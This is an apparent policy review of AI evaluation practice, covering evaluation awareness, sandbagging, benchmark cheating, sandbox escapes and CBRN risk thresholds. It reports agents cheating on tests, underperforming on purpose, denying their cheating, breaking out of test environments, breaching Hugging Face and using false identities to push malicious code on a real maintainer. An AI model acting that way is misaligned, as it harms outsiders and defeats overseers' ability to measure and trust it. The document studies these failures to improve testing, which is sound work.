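Many early reports of deceptive AI rested on much less evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at UK AISI (2025), criticised research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. It compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such stories without asking how often they would arise by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to show that his own chimpanzee could use language, but when he reviewed recordings of its training, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs and that the animal mostly signed at random until it got what it wanted.

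Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in research on scheming, which relied on striking anecdotes, lacked control conditions, and had no clear theory of what would count as scheming or what more ordinary explanation might fit. They also objected to words that attribute human mental states to a model without good reason. In one experiment they review, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then showed it that its developers wanted something else. If the model then disables a safeguard, it may be scheming or it may be following the instruction. A control condition without that instruction would help to distinguish the two.

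One reasonable reply is that a single well-documented case shows that a model can do something. Another is that an instruction to pursue a goal at all costs is a fair way to test ability, as long as nobody presents the result as a tendency. Summerfield and colleagues asked for better methods because they took the danger seriously. They accept that scheming is possible in principle. Models learn from text full of people plotting, and training can reward behaviour that its designers did not want.

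UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, agents in the institute's own hacking tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. This strengthens the case for concern because it shows that such behaviour can occur outside contrived scenarios, though it does not show how often.

UK AISI's later tests meet several of the critics' demands. The institute reports rates over 100 or more scenarios instead of a few alarming transcripts. Adding the sentence about scope made a properly controlled comparison, since the rest of the instructions stayed the same, and so did adding facts to Mythos 5's notes. The 2025 Claude tests also checked for unconscious prompting. The evaluator's instructions told it to find misbehaviour, and it sometimes reworked harmless tasks to look suspicious. When Souly and colleagues removed that instruction for ordinary research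 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often and the early Opus 4.5 slightly more often.

The wording has also improved. "Unsanctioned" describes what a model did without making a claim about its mind. "Motivated reasoning" does make such a claim, but Järviniemi and colleagues tie it to 15 kinds of invalid argument that can be counted. The behavior is still poorly explained. They suspect that training rewards finishing the task too strongly, but they lack the training details needed to test this.

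### What a rate per scenario means

Astra's 29% is the share of runs in which it attacked, across 100 scenarios that UK AISI designed to make such attacks likely. The AI model that wrote them had guidance on which situations tend to bring out the behaviour. To forecast how often a model would misbehave in real use, one would also need to know how common each kind of situation is:

rate in real use = sum of (share of tasks of each kind × rate of misbehaviour in that kind)

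If one in 10,000 of a model's tasks resembled these scenarios, and the model behaved well in all the others, a 29% attack rate would mean 29 attacks per million tasks. At one in 100, there would be 2,900. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the real share of such tasks. Deployed filters would also block some attempts.

Even the ranking of models depends on the choice of scenarios. OpenAI built its own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards did so at a rate of 48%, and Astra at 0%. UK AISI ranked the two models in the opposite order, but both results can be correct for their own scenarios. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish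 reliability across settings".

If a government bases a benchmark on one set of scenarios, its choice of scenarios may determine which model ranks highest. It would do better to use sets from several independent teams and publish the result for each. Designed scenarios are more dependable for measuring the effect of a change, such as a clearer instruction or a new round of training, than for comparing models, because the scenarios stay the same and only that change varies.

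Testers can also base their tests on real use. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a June 2026 benchmark called RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. This question suits a test of deception well because the true answer is always known. The benchmark draws on the ways real users ask it, in five languages, through text and speech.

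Samples of real use, by contrast, contain few of the situations that matter most. If a dangerous opportunity arises in one task in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing none. Testers would still need designed scenarios to learn what the model does with such opportunities, and deployment records to estimate how often they arise.

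## Models that recognise, cheat on or break out of tests

Every kind of test covered so far depends on the model treating the test as an ordinary task and staying within its limits. An AI model can behave differently when it recognises a test, just as a learner may drive well with an examiner in the car but badly alone.

Testers face four problems. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model look better behaved than it is. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes it look less able. Cheating, or reaching the goal in a way the testers did not intend, makes it look more able. In the worst cases, an agent breaks out of the test, or uses an internet connection that the testers left open, and acts on real systems and people. A model can show one of these problems without the others. For example, it may recognise a test and still do its best,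 and agents have attacked outsiders while reasoning that the outsiders were part of the exercise.

### Looking for signs that a model recognises a test

The simplest way to detect evaluation awareness is to search a model's chain of thought for remarks about tests. Evaluators can also ask the model afterwards what the task was for. Those with access to the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs, can check them for patterns that accompany suspicion of a test.

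These methods can give very different results for the same model. In the simulated supply-chain scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues ran at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The 2% may be too low, because a model doesn't write down everything that affects its behaviour. But asking about the task's purpose prompts the model to look for a hidden one, so the 45% may overstate what it recognised while working.

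*Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs in the model's activations that it was considering whether it was being tested. The model also remarked on tests in writing about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed this increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, so a count of written remarks can rise with little change in how a model reasons about tests.

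A fall in written remarks about being tested can also be misleading. Opus 4.6 made fewer such remarks than its predecessor, but Anthropic acknowledged in its safety report that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that report, predicted that later models would get better at recognising tests and say so less often. The later evidence is mixed. Anthropic reported significantly more written awareness in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. It described the rate of awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated that model's awareness, and that reading the chain of thought misses reasoning the model doesn't write down.

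Test environments also contain clues about who runs them. In April 2026, UK AISI reported putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) on its research platform. The institute had tried to hide identifying information, but the agent still worked out the institute's name, a human operator's identity and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Why good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour

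Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, from simulation awareness, its recognition that its surroundings are artificial. A test can overstate the danger if the model thinks its targets are simulated and attacks more freely than it would in real use, or understate it if the model suspects its conduct is being tested and holds back.

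GPT-6 Astra had the most simulation awareness of the eight models tested. In 89% of runs, its chain of thought included a correct statement that the results of its commands were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for every other model. The researchers left Astra out of their reconstruction of the July incident because they could not be confident in the results. Astra's attack rate in the main set of scenarios is also harder to interpret, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

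Evaluation awareness affects the low scores. Claude models newer than Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often than it did. The improvement could come from better training, better recognition of tests or both, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. The arithmetic shows how large the effect could be:

measured rate = (share of runs recognised × rate when recognised) + (share not recognised × rate when not recognised)

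Suppose a model recognises 80% of scenarios as tests and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of the rest. Its measured attack rate would be 2%, even though it would attack in 10% of real situations that don't look like tests.

Testers can't rely only on the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test. The model may still suspect a test in those runs without saying so, and the runs may come from scenarios that differ in other ways, such as offering fewer chances to attack.

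A model that suspected a test as often during real work as during evaluations might behave well in real work too. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that test awareness was not yet distorting Opus 4.6's results much. But some models also reason during real use that they are in a simulation, which can make an attack seem harmless to them. Mythos 5 targeted a real software maintainer in July while stating that the person was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

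### Known cases of sandbagging

Sandbagging is hard to study because nobody knows a model's true ability in advance. Researchers can avoid this problem by preparing models that deliberately underperform and checking whether detectors identify them. In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of one such exercise, an "auditing game" that tested ten detection methods.

False alarms would be a serious problem in routine testing. If 5 of every 100 test results involved sandbagging, a detector that caught 80% of those cases and wrongly flagged 20% of the others would raise 23 alarms, 19 of them false.

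A model that sandbags without anyone preparing it to might be easier or harder to catch than the ones in the game. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on some safety work, so such cases exist, but this doesn't show how many others went unnoticed. Telling a model about the check may also affect the result. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Mythos Preview clearly remarked on being tested, for example, when evaluators told it they were assessing it for sandbagging.

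For weapons tests, extra training can help reveal what a model can do, whether or not a low score was deliberate. But the developer has to let the government retrain the model or do the training itself, and the training needs correct answers to questions like those on the test. A secret benchmark would become less secret if the developer did the training.

### CAISI's search for cheating

In late 2025, the US centre built an AI tool to search the records of its past agent tests for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators implemented it. They divide it into solution contamination, where the agent finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. Solution contamination happens during the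 test, so keeping questions out of a model's training data does not prevent it.

The centre ran the tool on three benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from past competitions, many of which have published solutions. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real software faults that newer versions have already fixed. CVE-Bench requires agents to exploit known security flaws. People checked each successful case the tool found.

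| Benchmark | How models cheated | Cases found | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Looked up newer code containing the fix | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Passed the checks without properly fixing the fault | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 tasks) | Got the required result without using the intended flaw | Five models | 4.8% |

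The percentages are lower limits because the tool may have missed some cases. They also average over all the models, including many that never cheated successfully. If GPT-5's three cases on Cybench had all come from a single pass through the 40 tasks, they would have added 7.5 percentage points to its score for that pass, which could easily change a ranking. Only the two newer and more capable models succeeded in cheating this way.

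Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. CAISI found that all 14 models it checked had tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle without solving it, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents rewrote the tests used to score their work, but the scoring system restored the originals first.

Hamin and Edelman recommend three practices:

1. Review transcripts for cheating, using AI tools to help people get through large numbers of them.
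2. Prevent cheating by closing loopholes in the tasks and stating the rules clearly in the prompt.
3. Agree on standard rules for each benchmark about what agents may use, so that different evaluators' results are comparable.

The third would matter most if several governments used the same benchmark, because scores from agents with open internet access cannot be compared with scores from agents without it, even if neither cheats.

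In a weapons test, a score that includes answers found online also overstates uplift, since an attacker could find the same pages.

### Cheating at UK AISI

UK AISI's July 2026 paper, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. An AI monitor searched the records of hacking tests, and every model in the analysis had attempted to cheat. The paper's figures are higher than those in CAISI's earlier review, but they count attempts rather than successes, so they don't show that cheating has become more common.

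The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If all five models had about 475 runs, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that training details matter more.

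When asked about their conduct, the models did not consistently admit to attempts to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. They may sometimes have misunderstood the rules, so a false denial was not necessarily deception. Their chains of thought often did not mention the cheating, but in other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

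UK AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any measurement of ability. Reading them takes time, which is scarce before a release. The institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published results. It also says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

One hacking task in the UK AISI tests was impossible because of a mistake in its setup. The agent kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. A security alert went off, and the attempt failed. UK AISI published this account on 21 July, a week before it discovered a much more serious case.

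### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Also on 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal hacking evaluations had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and then broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. CSIS reports that the models took test solutions, which helped them cheat on the evaluation.

Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before, without knowing which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. OpenAI said several of its models were involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It also said it had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the evaluation.

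The stolen solutions meant the test no longer measured how well the models could solve its tasks. But the breach was stronger evidence of hacking ability than a high score would have been, because the target was a real company's network.

There were warning signs before the breach. Weeks earlier, according to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI's models had coordinated with one another to cheat on training tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI noticed after an outage, fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days the models had restored their means of communication, which they later used during the breach.

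### UK AISI's agents and real people

UK AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July and reported it on 4 August. It had been comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. In 10 of the runs, it found 19 actions that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations.

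Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used false identities to press a real maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but conceded that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

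Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These are poor estimates of how often either model would do so, because the runs were not independent. Agents left messages, accounts and instructions on a public website, and agents in later runs found and used them. According to OpenAI (2026), Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left in public.

UK AISI had allowed the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of the test environment. Nobody had told them to deceive people, though they also had no instructions on how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. This explains only part of the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

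The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Staff noticed it through general security monitoring because the evaluation had no live monitoring.

### Other tests that reached real systems

Several other tests had reached the internet by mistake. The testing company Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access when they did. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site.

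Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models that had also been told they were offline gained access to outsiders' systems. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Reviewing records can therefore miss an incident or find it only months later.

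Tests that don't measure hacking ability also carry this danger. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that in October 2026 agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff. They did not reach any private data.

### The pause and the new precautions

UK AISI stopped its highest-risk hacking evaluations after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after making three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

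It tightened control of internet access, which staff now have to justify for each evaluation, and introduced monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. It also added checks to its evaluation design to confirm that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Tasks that were accidentally impossible had preceded or contributed to trouble at both OpenAI and UK AISI, and failing such a task doesn't measure an agent's ability.

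The institute now says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves (UK AISI, October 2026). The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, likewise warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting what agents can access, giving them credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

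An AI monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may be misled by it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in an incident at the company, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A rule that blocks connections to unapproved addresses applies regardless of the agent's reasoning.

### Where realism and containment conflict

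Some precautions make a score more trustworthy, some protect the public, and several do one at the expense of the other.

| Precaution | Effect on the score | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts afterwards | Removes successes due to cheating | Finds harm only after it has happened |
| Checking that tasks are solvable | Removes meaningless failures | Removes one likely cause of rule-breaking |
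| Restricting internet access | Prevents answers being looked up, but may understate ability | Closes most routes to outsiders |
| Simulating the internet | Lets testers observe attacks, but models may recognise it | Keeps outsiders out of reach |
| Blocking forbidden actions live | Ends some runs before the outcome is known | Stops harm early |
| Stating limits in the prompt | Makes rule-breaking clearer, but changes how often it occurs | Reduces harm without preventing it |

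The hardest choice is whether to give the agent internet access. Real attackers can download tools and read documentation, so a test without internet access may understate what the agent could do for them. UK AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Allowing only approved sites would be more realistic than blocking access entirely, but testers have to guess which sites a capable attacker would use.

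A simulated internet avoids the danger to outsiders and lets testers see how far an attack would go. It worked reasonably well for most of the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, but Astra's 89% shows how it can fail. A more convincing simulation would help, and UK AISI is working on that. But awareness rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol and again to Astra, so testers may have to keep improving their simulations just to maintain the quality of their results.

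Adding one sentence about scope sharply reduced Astra's simulated attacks. Testers should always include such a sentence when measuring hacking skill, since they have no reason to leave the limits vague. They may deliberately omit it when studying the model's tendencies, because real users often give vague instructions, but they should do this in a simulation, where a model that misbehaves cannot reach real people.

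If a monitor stops an agent as it begins to contact a stranger, the tester can't tell whether it would have gone further. Scoring the blocked run as harmless would make the model look safer, and scoring it as a completed attack would make it look worse. Recording each stage separately, as UK AISI did in its supply-chain simulations, lets the tester report the attempt without guessing the outcome.

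CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real systems such as classified networks and advanced laboratories, and that testers should not try to make them do so after the recent containment failures. A low score from a tightly contained test may reflect the restrictions as much as the model, so readers need to know which tools and connections the agent had.

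## Setting a pass mark from a model of risk

Before a government can act on a test score, someone has to choose the score at which a decision changes and explain why it should change there rather than ten points higher. Even if testers trust a virology score of 61%, they can't tell from that number alone whether the model is safe or dangerous.

Researchers and officials have published three ways to justify a pass mark. Evaluators can compare the model with human experts, compare it with the tools attackers already have, or estimate how much harm the model would add. The harm estimate comes closest to what a government wants to know, but it requires the most guesswork.

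### Experts as the yardstick

The simplest pass mark is the expert baseline, the score that specialists get on the same test, because setting it requires only a test and some specialists to take it. But a model doesn't necessarily become dangerous at that score. An attacker may need much less knowledge than a virologist has, or may have the knowledge but no laboratory.

Leading models have also reached expert-level scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats such scores as a precondition for a biology threshold but not as its trigger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that the public benchmarks companies cite most often saturated quickly, with uncertain implications for risk. A score far below the experts' is still useful, because a government can then probably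 skip the expensive trial with human participants.

### Existing tools as the yardstick

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) is about marginal risk, the additional or new risk of misuse that a model introduces. It is voluntary guidance, mainly for developers. The second draft came out in January 2025, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version.

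Under the draft, a developer first writes "threat profiles". Each one describes a type of attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the harm that could follow. The developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, allowing for the tools the attacker already has, the physical obstacles, and the number of people with the motive and means to try. Finally, the developer chooses safeguards in proportion to the risk.

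NIST leaves the pass mark to each organisation's own "risk tolerance", which may change as the expected benefits of a model grow. Two companies could therefore both follow the guidance, test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions.

The result also depends on which tools count as existing. NIST includes other AI models, which is sensible for a single release because withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is free to download. Over several releases, however, including them can hide a large change. If five successive models each raised an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the one before, each increase would look small, but the chance would end up about 2.5 times as high.

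A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares a model with the tools available in 2021 for its main biological and chemical threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing with the best AI models of 2023 for its upper threshold.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind uses a moving baseline to decide whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. The company reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected, releasing its own probably adds little risk. That may be right in any given case, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard. A government can use both a fixed baseline, to track the total change in risk, and a moving one, to see what blocking a particular release would achieve.

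### Expected harm, step by step

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit published method for getting from a safeguard test to a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns an imaginary company whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The company has to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold, T.

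A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The calculation is mostly about time because attackers give up when an attempt takes too long. A model makes an attack more likely by saving them time, and safeguards reduce this effect by slowing them down.

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

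The average takes into account how long different attackers will persist. If p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how the time attackers are willing to spend is distributed, then:

average chance of success = ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The company works through four steps:

1. **Risk without the model.** Experts estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with time using only other tools, and how long novices will keep trying.
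2. **Risk with the model unprotected.** Experts use tests of the model's abilities to draw a new curve. It rises sooner, so more attackers succeed before they lose patience.
3. **Risk with safeguards.** The company measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards and moves the second curve later by that amount.
4. **The remaining difference.** The company subtracts the first risk from the third and compares the result with T.

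The shift in the third step has a formula. Suppose a novice needs r answers and can use Q of them a day. Without safeguards this takes r/Q days. With safeguards it takes an extra E(r), the time spent evading them, so the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

(The paper's formula for the first step contains the curve for the unprotected model. This is evidently a slip, since the definitions call for the curve without AI.)

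The method can give a negative result when safeguards waste more of an attacker's time than the model saves. A real attacker would stop using the model, so a negative result should count as zero.

Most of the inputs are guesses, though informed ones.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers persist | Expert judgement |
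| Chance of success without the model | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model | Expert judgement based on ability tests |
| Useful requests per day | Expert judgement based on ability tests |
| Time needed to evade safeguards | Red-team measurements, adjusted and extrapolated |

For the last input, specialists write a representative set of harmful requests and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. Evaluators grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model gives). Red-teamers keep their accounts even when they trigger a ban, so that their work isn't interrupted. Evaluators instead add a time penalty for each ban, based on a separate test of how hard it is to get a new account. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to earn a bonus for breaking the safeguards and to own no shares in the company.

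They also list six simplifying assumptions. They describe some of these as false but say they can be made cautious. One is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. If easy access to a model led more people to try, the calculation would leave out the increase unless experts had already allowed for it. Another is that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A third is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would if the model had no safeguards.

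The method also shows why the hours a red team needs to find a universal jailbreak are not enough to set a pass mark. Several hours of expert work is a small delay in an attempt that lasts weeks, and anyone who can reuse the jailbreak is delayed only once. Safeguards that delay the attacker repeatedly, such as bans and rapid repairs, matter more here.

Since a jailbreak may appear after release, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed T. The imaginary company promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary. It is short enough only because attempts are slow, and it would be far too long for an attack that takes a few days to prepare.

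Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they do not say what T should be. They suggest that a company turn the risk levels in its own policy into numbers, so that a protected model poses no more risk than a weaker, unprotected one at a lower level. The choice of T then depends on the company's policy. The model is still useful in practice because a regulator can dispute each input separately. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one way, though not the only one, to connect safeguard tests to release decisions.

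### What is missing for biology

Anterola and colleagues wanted thresholds that every company could share and outsiders could audit. They also start from expected harm, which they calculate for each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The method compares the result with and without AI, adds up the differences, and adjusts for how the developer releases the model. The differences count for more if the weights are open than if the model is a public service, and for less if only vetted users have access. The method's six steps, which come from earlier work by Murray and colleagues, are to define the scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of what AI can do, estimate the uplift, and combine everything into a total.

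For hacking, this led to a usable minimum. A model would need stronger safeguards if it ever completed the simulated network attack The Last Ones within a fixed computing budget. The rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering the need for stronger safeguards. But with the type of interval chosen, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the requirement doesn't prevent this.

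They could not set a minimum for biology. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. If a stage can be completed in several ways, they use the chance that at least one works. But there are almost no real cases, so the estimates have to come from experts reasoning about hypothetical attacks.

They also could not find a suitable test for setting the threshold. They wanted one that was relevant to the risk, that others had validated, and on which models could still score higher.

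| Indicator | Saturated? | Validated? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biothreat questions | Yes | Yes | Planning |
| ProtocolQA | Nearly | Yes | Planning and troubleshooting protocols |
| Virology Capabilities Test | No | Yes | Practical laboratory knowledge |
| TroubleshootingBench | No | By OpenAI and a partner | Practical laboratory knowledge |
| Predicting function from genetic sequences | No | By Anthropic only | Biological design |
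| Expert uplift trials | Not applicable | By Anthropic only | Closest to the whole chain |

The evidence differs greatly between stages. Models score near the maximum on planning questions but still have room to improve on the virology test. In trials of the fuller task, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as its warning sign. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

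Anterola and colleagues warn that these were small trials without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance. The later model may also have detected that it was being tested and underperformed. The term "full chain" overstates what these trials tested, because the figures are scores for written protocols. The gap between models' saturated scores on knowledge tests and their uncertain ability to help with a whole attack may therefore be even wider than the table suggests.

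They do describe the minimum they would set if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. A model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the result exceeded, say, a doubling of the chance of success. This rule is cautious because it would apply whenever the estimates left more than a 10% chance of an uplift that large. The uplift would also have to come mainly from acquiring materials, preparing the weapon and delivering it, which they consider the real bottlenecks.

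That last condition fits poorly with their own formula, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage, so doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance. A model that raised a novice's chance of planning well from 20% to 40% would double the chance of a successful attack, however hard the later stages remained. A better argument for the condition is that a tiny chance is still tiny after it doubles. But whether the doubled chance is tolerable depends on the number of attempts and the harm from each success. The researchers give no figures for these in biology, so their proposed minimum limits relative uplift, not expected harm.

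They also expect the bottlenecks to weaken as laboratory automation and biological design tools improve, so any estimate for those stages would need regular revision.

Google DeepMind has tried to estimate the expected harm from CBRN misuse. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, from November 2025, calls the estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little data, and the company uses them to decide which scenarios deserve most attention. This use is more modest and safer than setting a pass mark, because a ranking of scenarios can still be useful despite errors that would make a numerical limit useless.

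### How companies word their CBRN thresholds

The three leading American developers describe their lower thresholds in similar terms. The Google wording below is from September 2025, as Anterola and colleagues quote it.

| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of this kind |
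| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without people |
| Google DeepMind | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause severe additional expected harm | No equivalent |

The companies agree more on wording than on a level of risk, since none of them gives a number for "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe". The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's lower threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

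Outsiders also cannot easily check a company's verdict. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets indicative test scores in advance but makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds to flag models that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may move an alert threshold if it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the April 2026 update, which added lower "tracked" levels for significant risks, but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement.

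The companies' thresholds also differ in which weapons they cover. Google's applies to all four kinds, while Anthropic's thresholds and OpenAI's two higher tiers cover only chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic changed its upper threshold in 2026. The April version covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that many models already met this wording if it was read literally, but said the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind. Under the July version, a model meets the threshold if it can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists across the whole process from design to use.

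The new wording is clearer and easier to test, but also harder to meet. Anthropic has judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which comes close to the April wording. A company may have good reasons to correct a badly written threshold, but if it does so as its models approach that threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is fixing the wording or loosening the standard. A government that wrote the threshold would also be tempted to loosen it, but would have to make the change in public.

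In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their best models as above the lower threshold, and Google did not. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic applied the corresponding protections to Claude Opus 4.8 but judged it below the upper threshold, and that OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry. Gemini 3 Pro reached Google's alert threshold but not the critical level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also stayed below the critical level. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president, said in July that no Google model had reached the critical level. Because the companies use different tests and definitions, these classifications do not show that Google's models were less dangerous.

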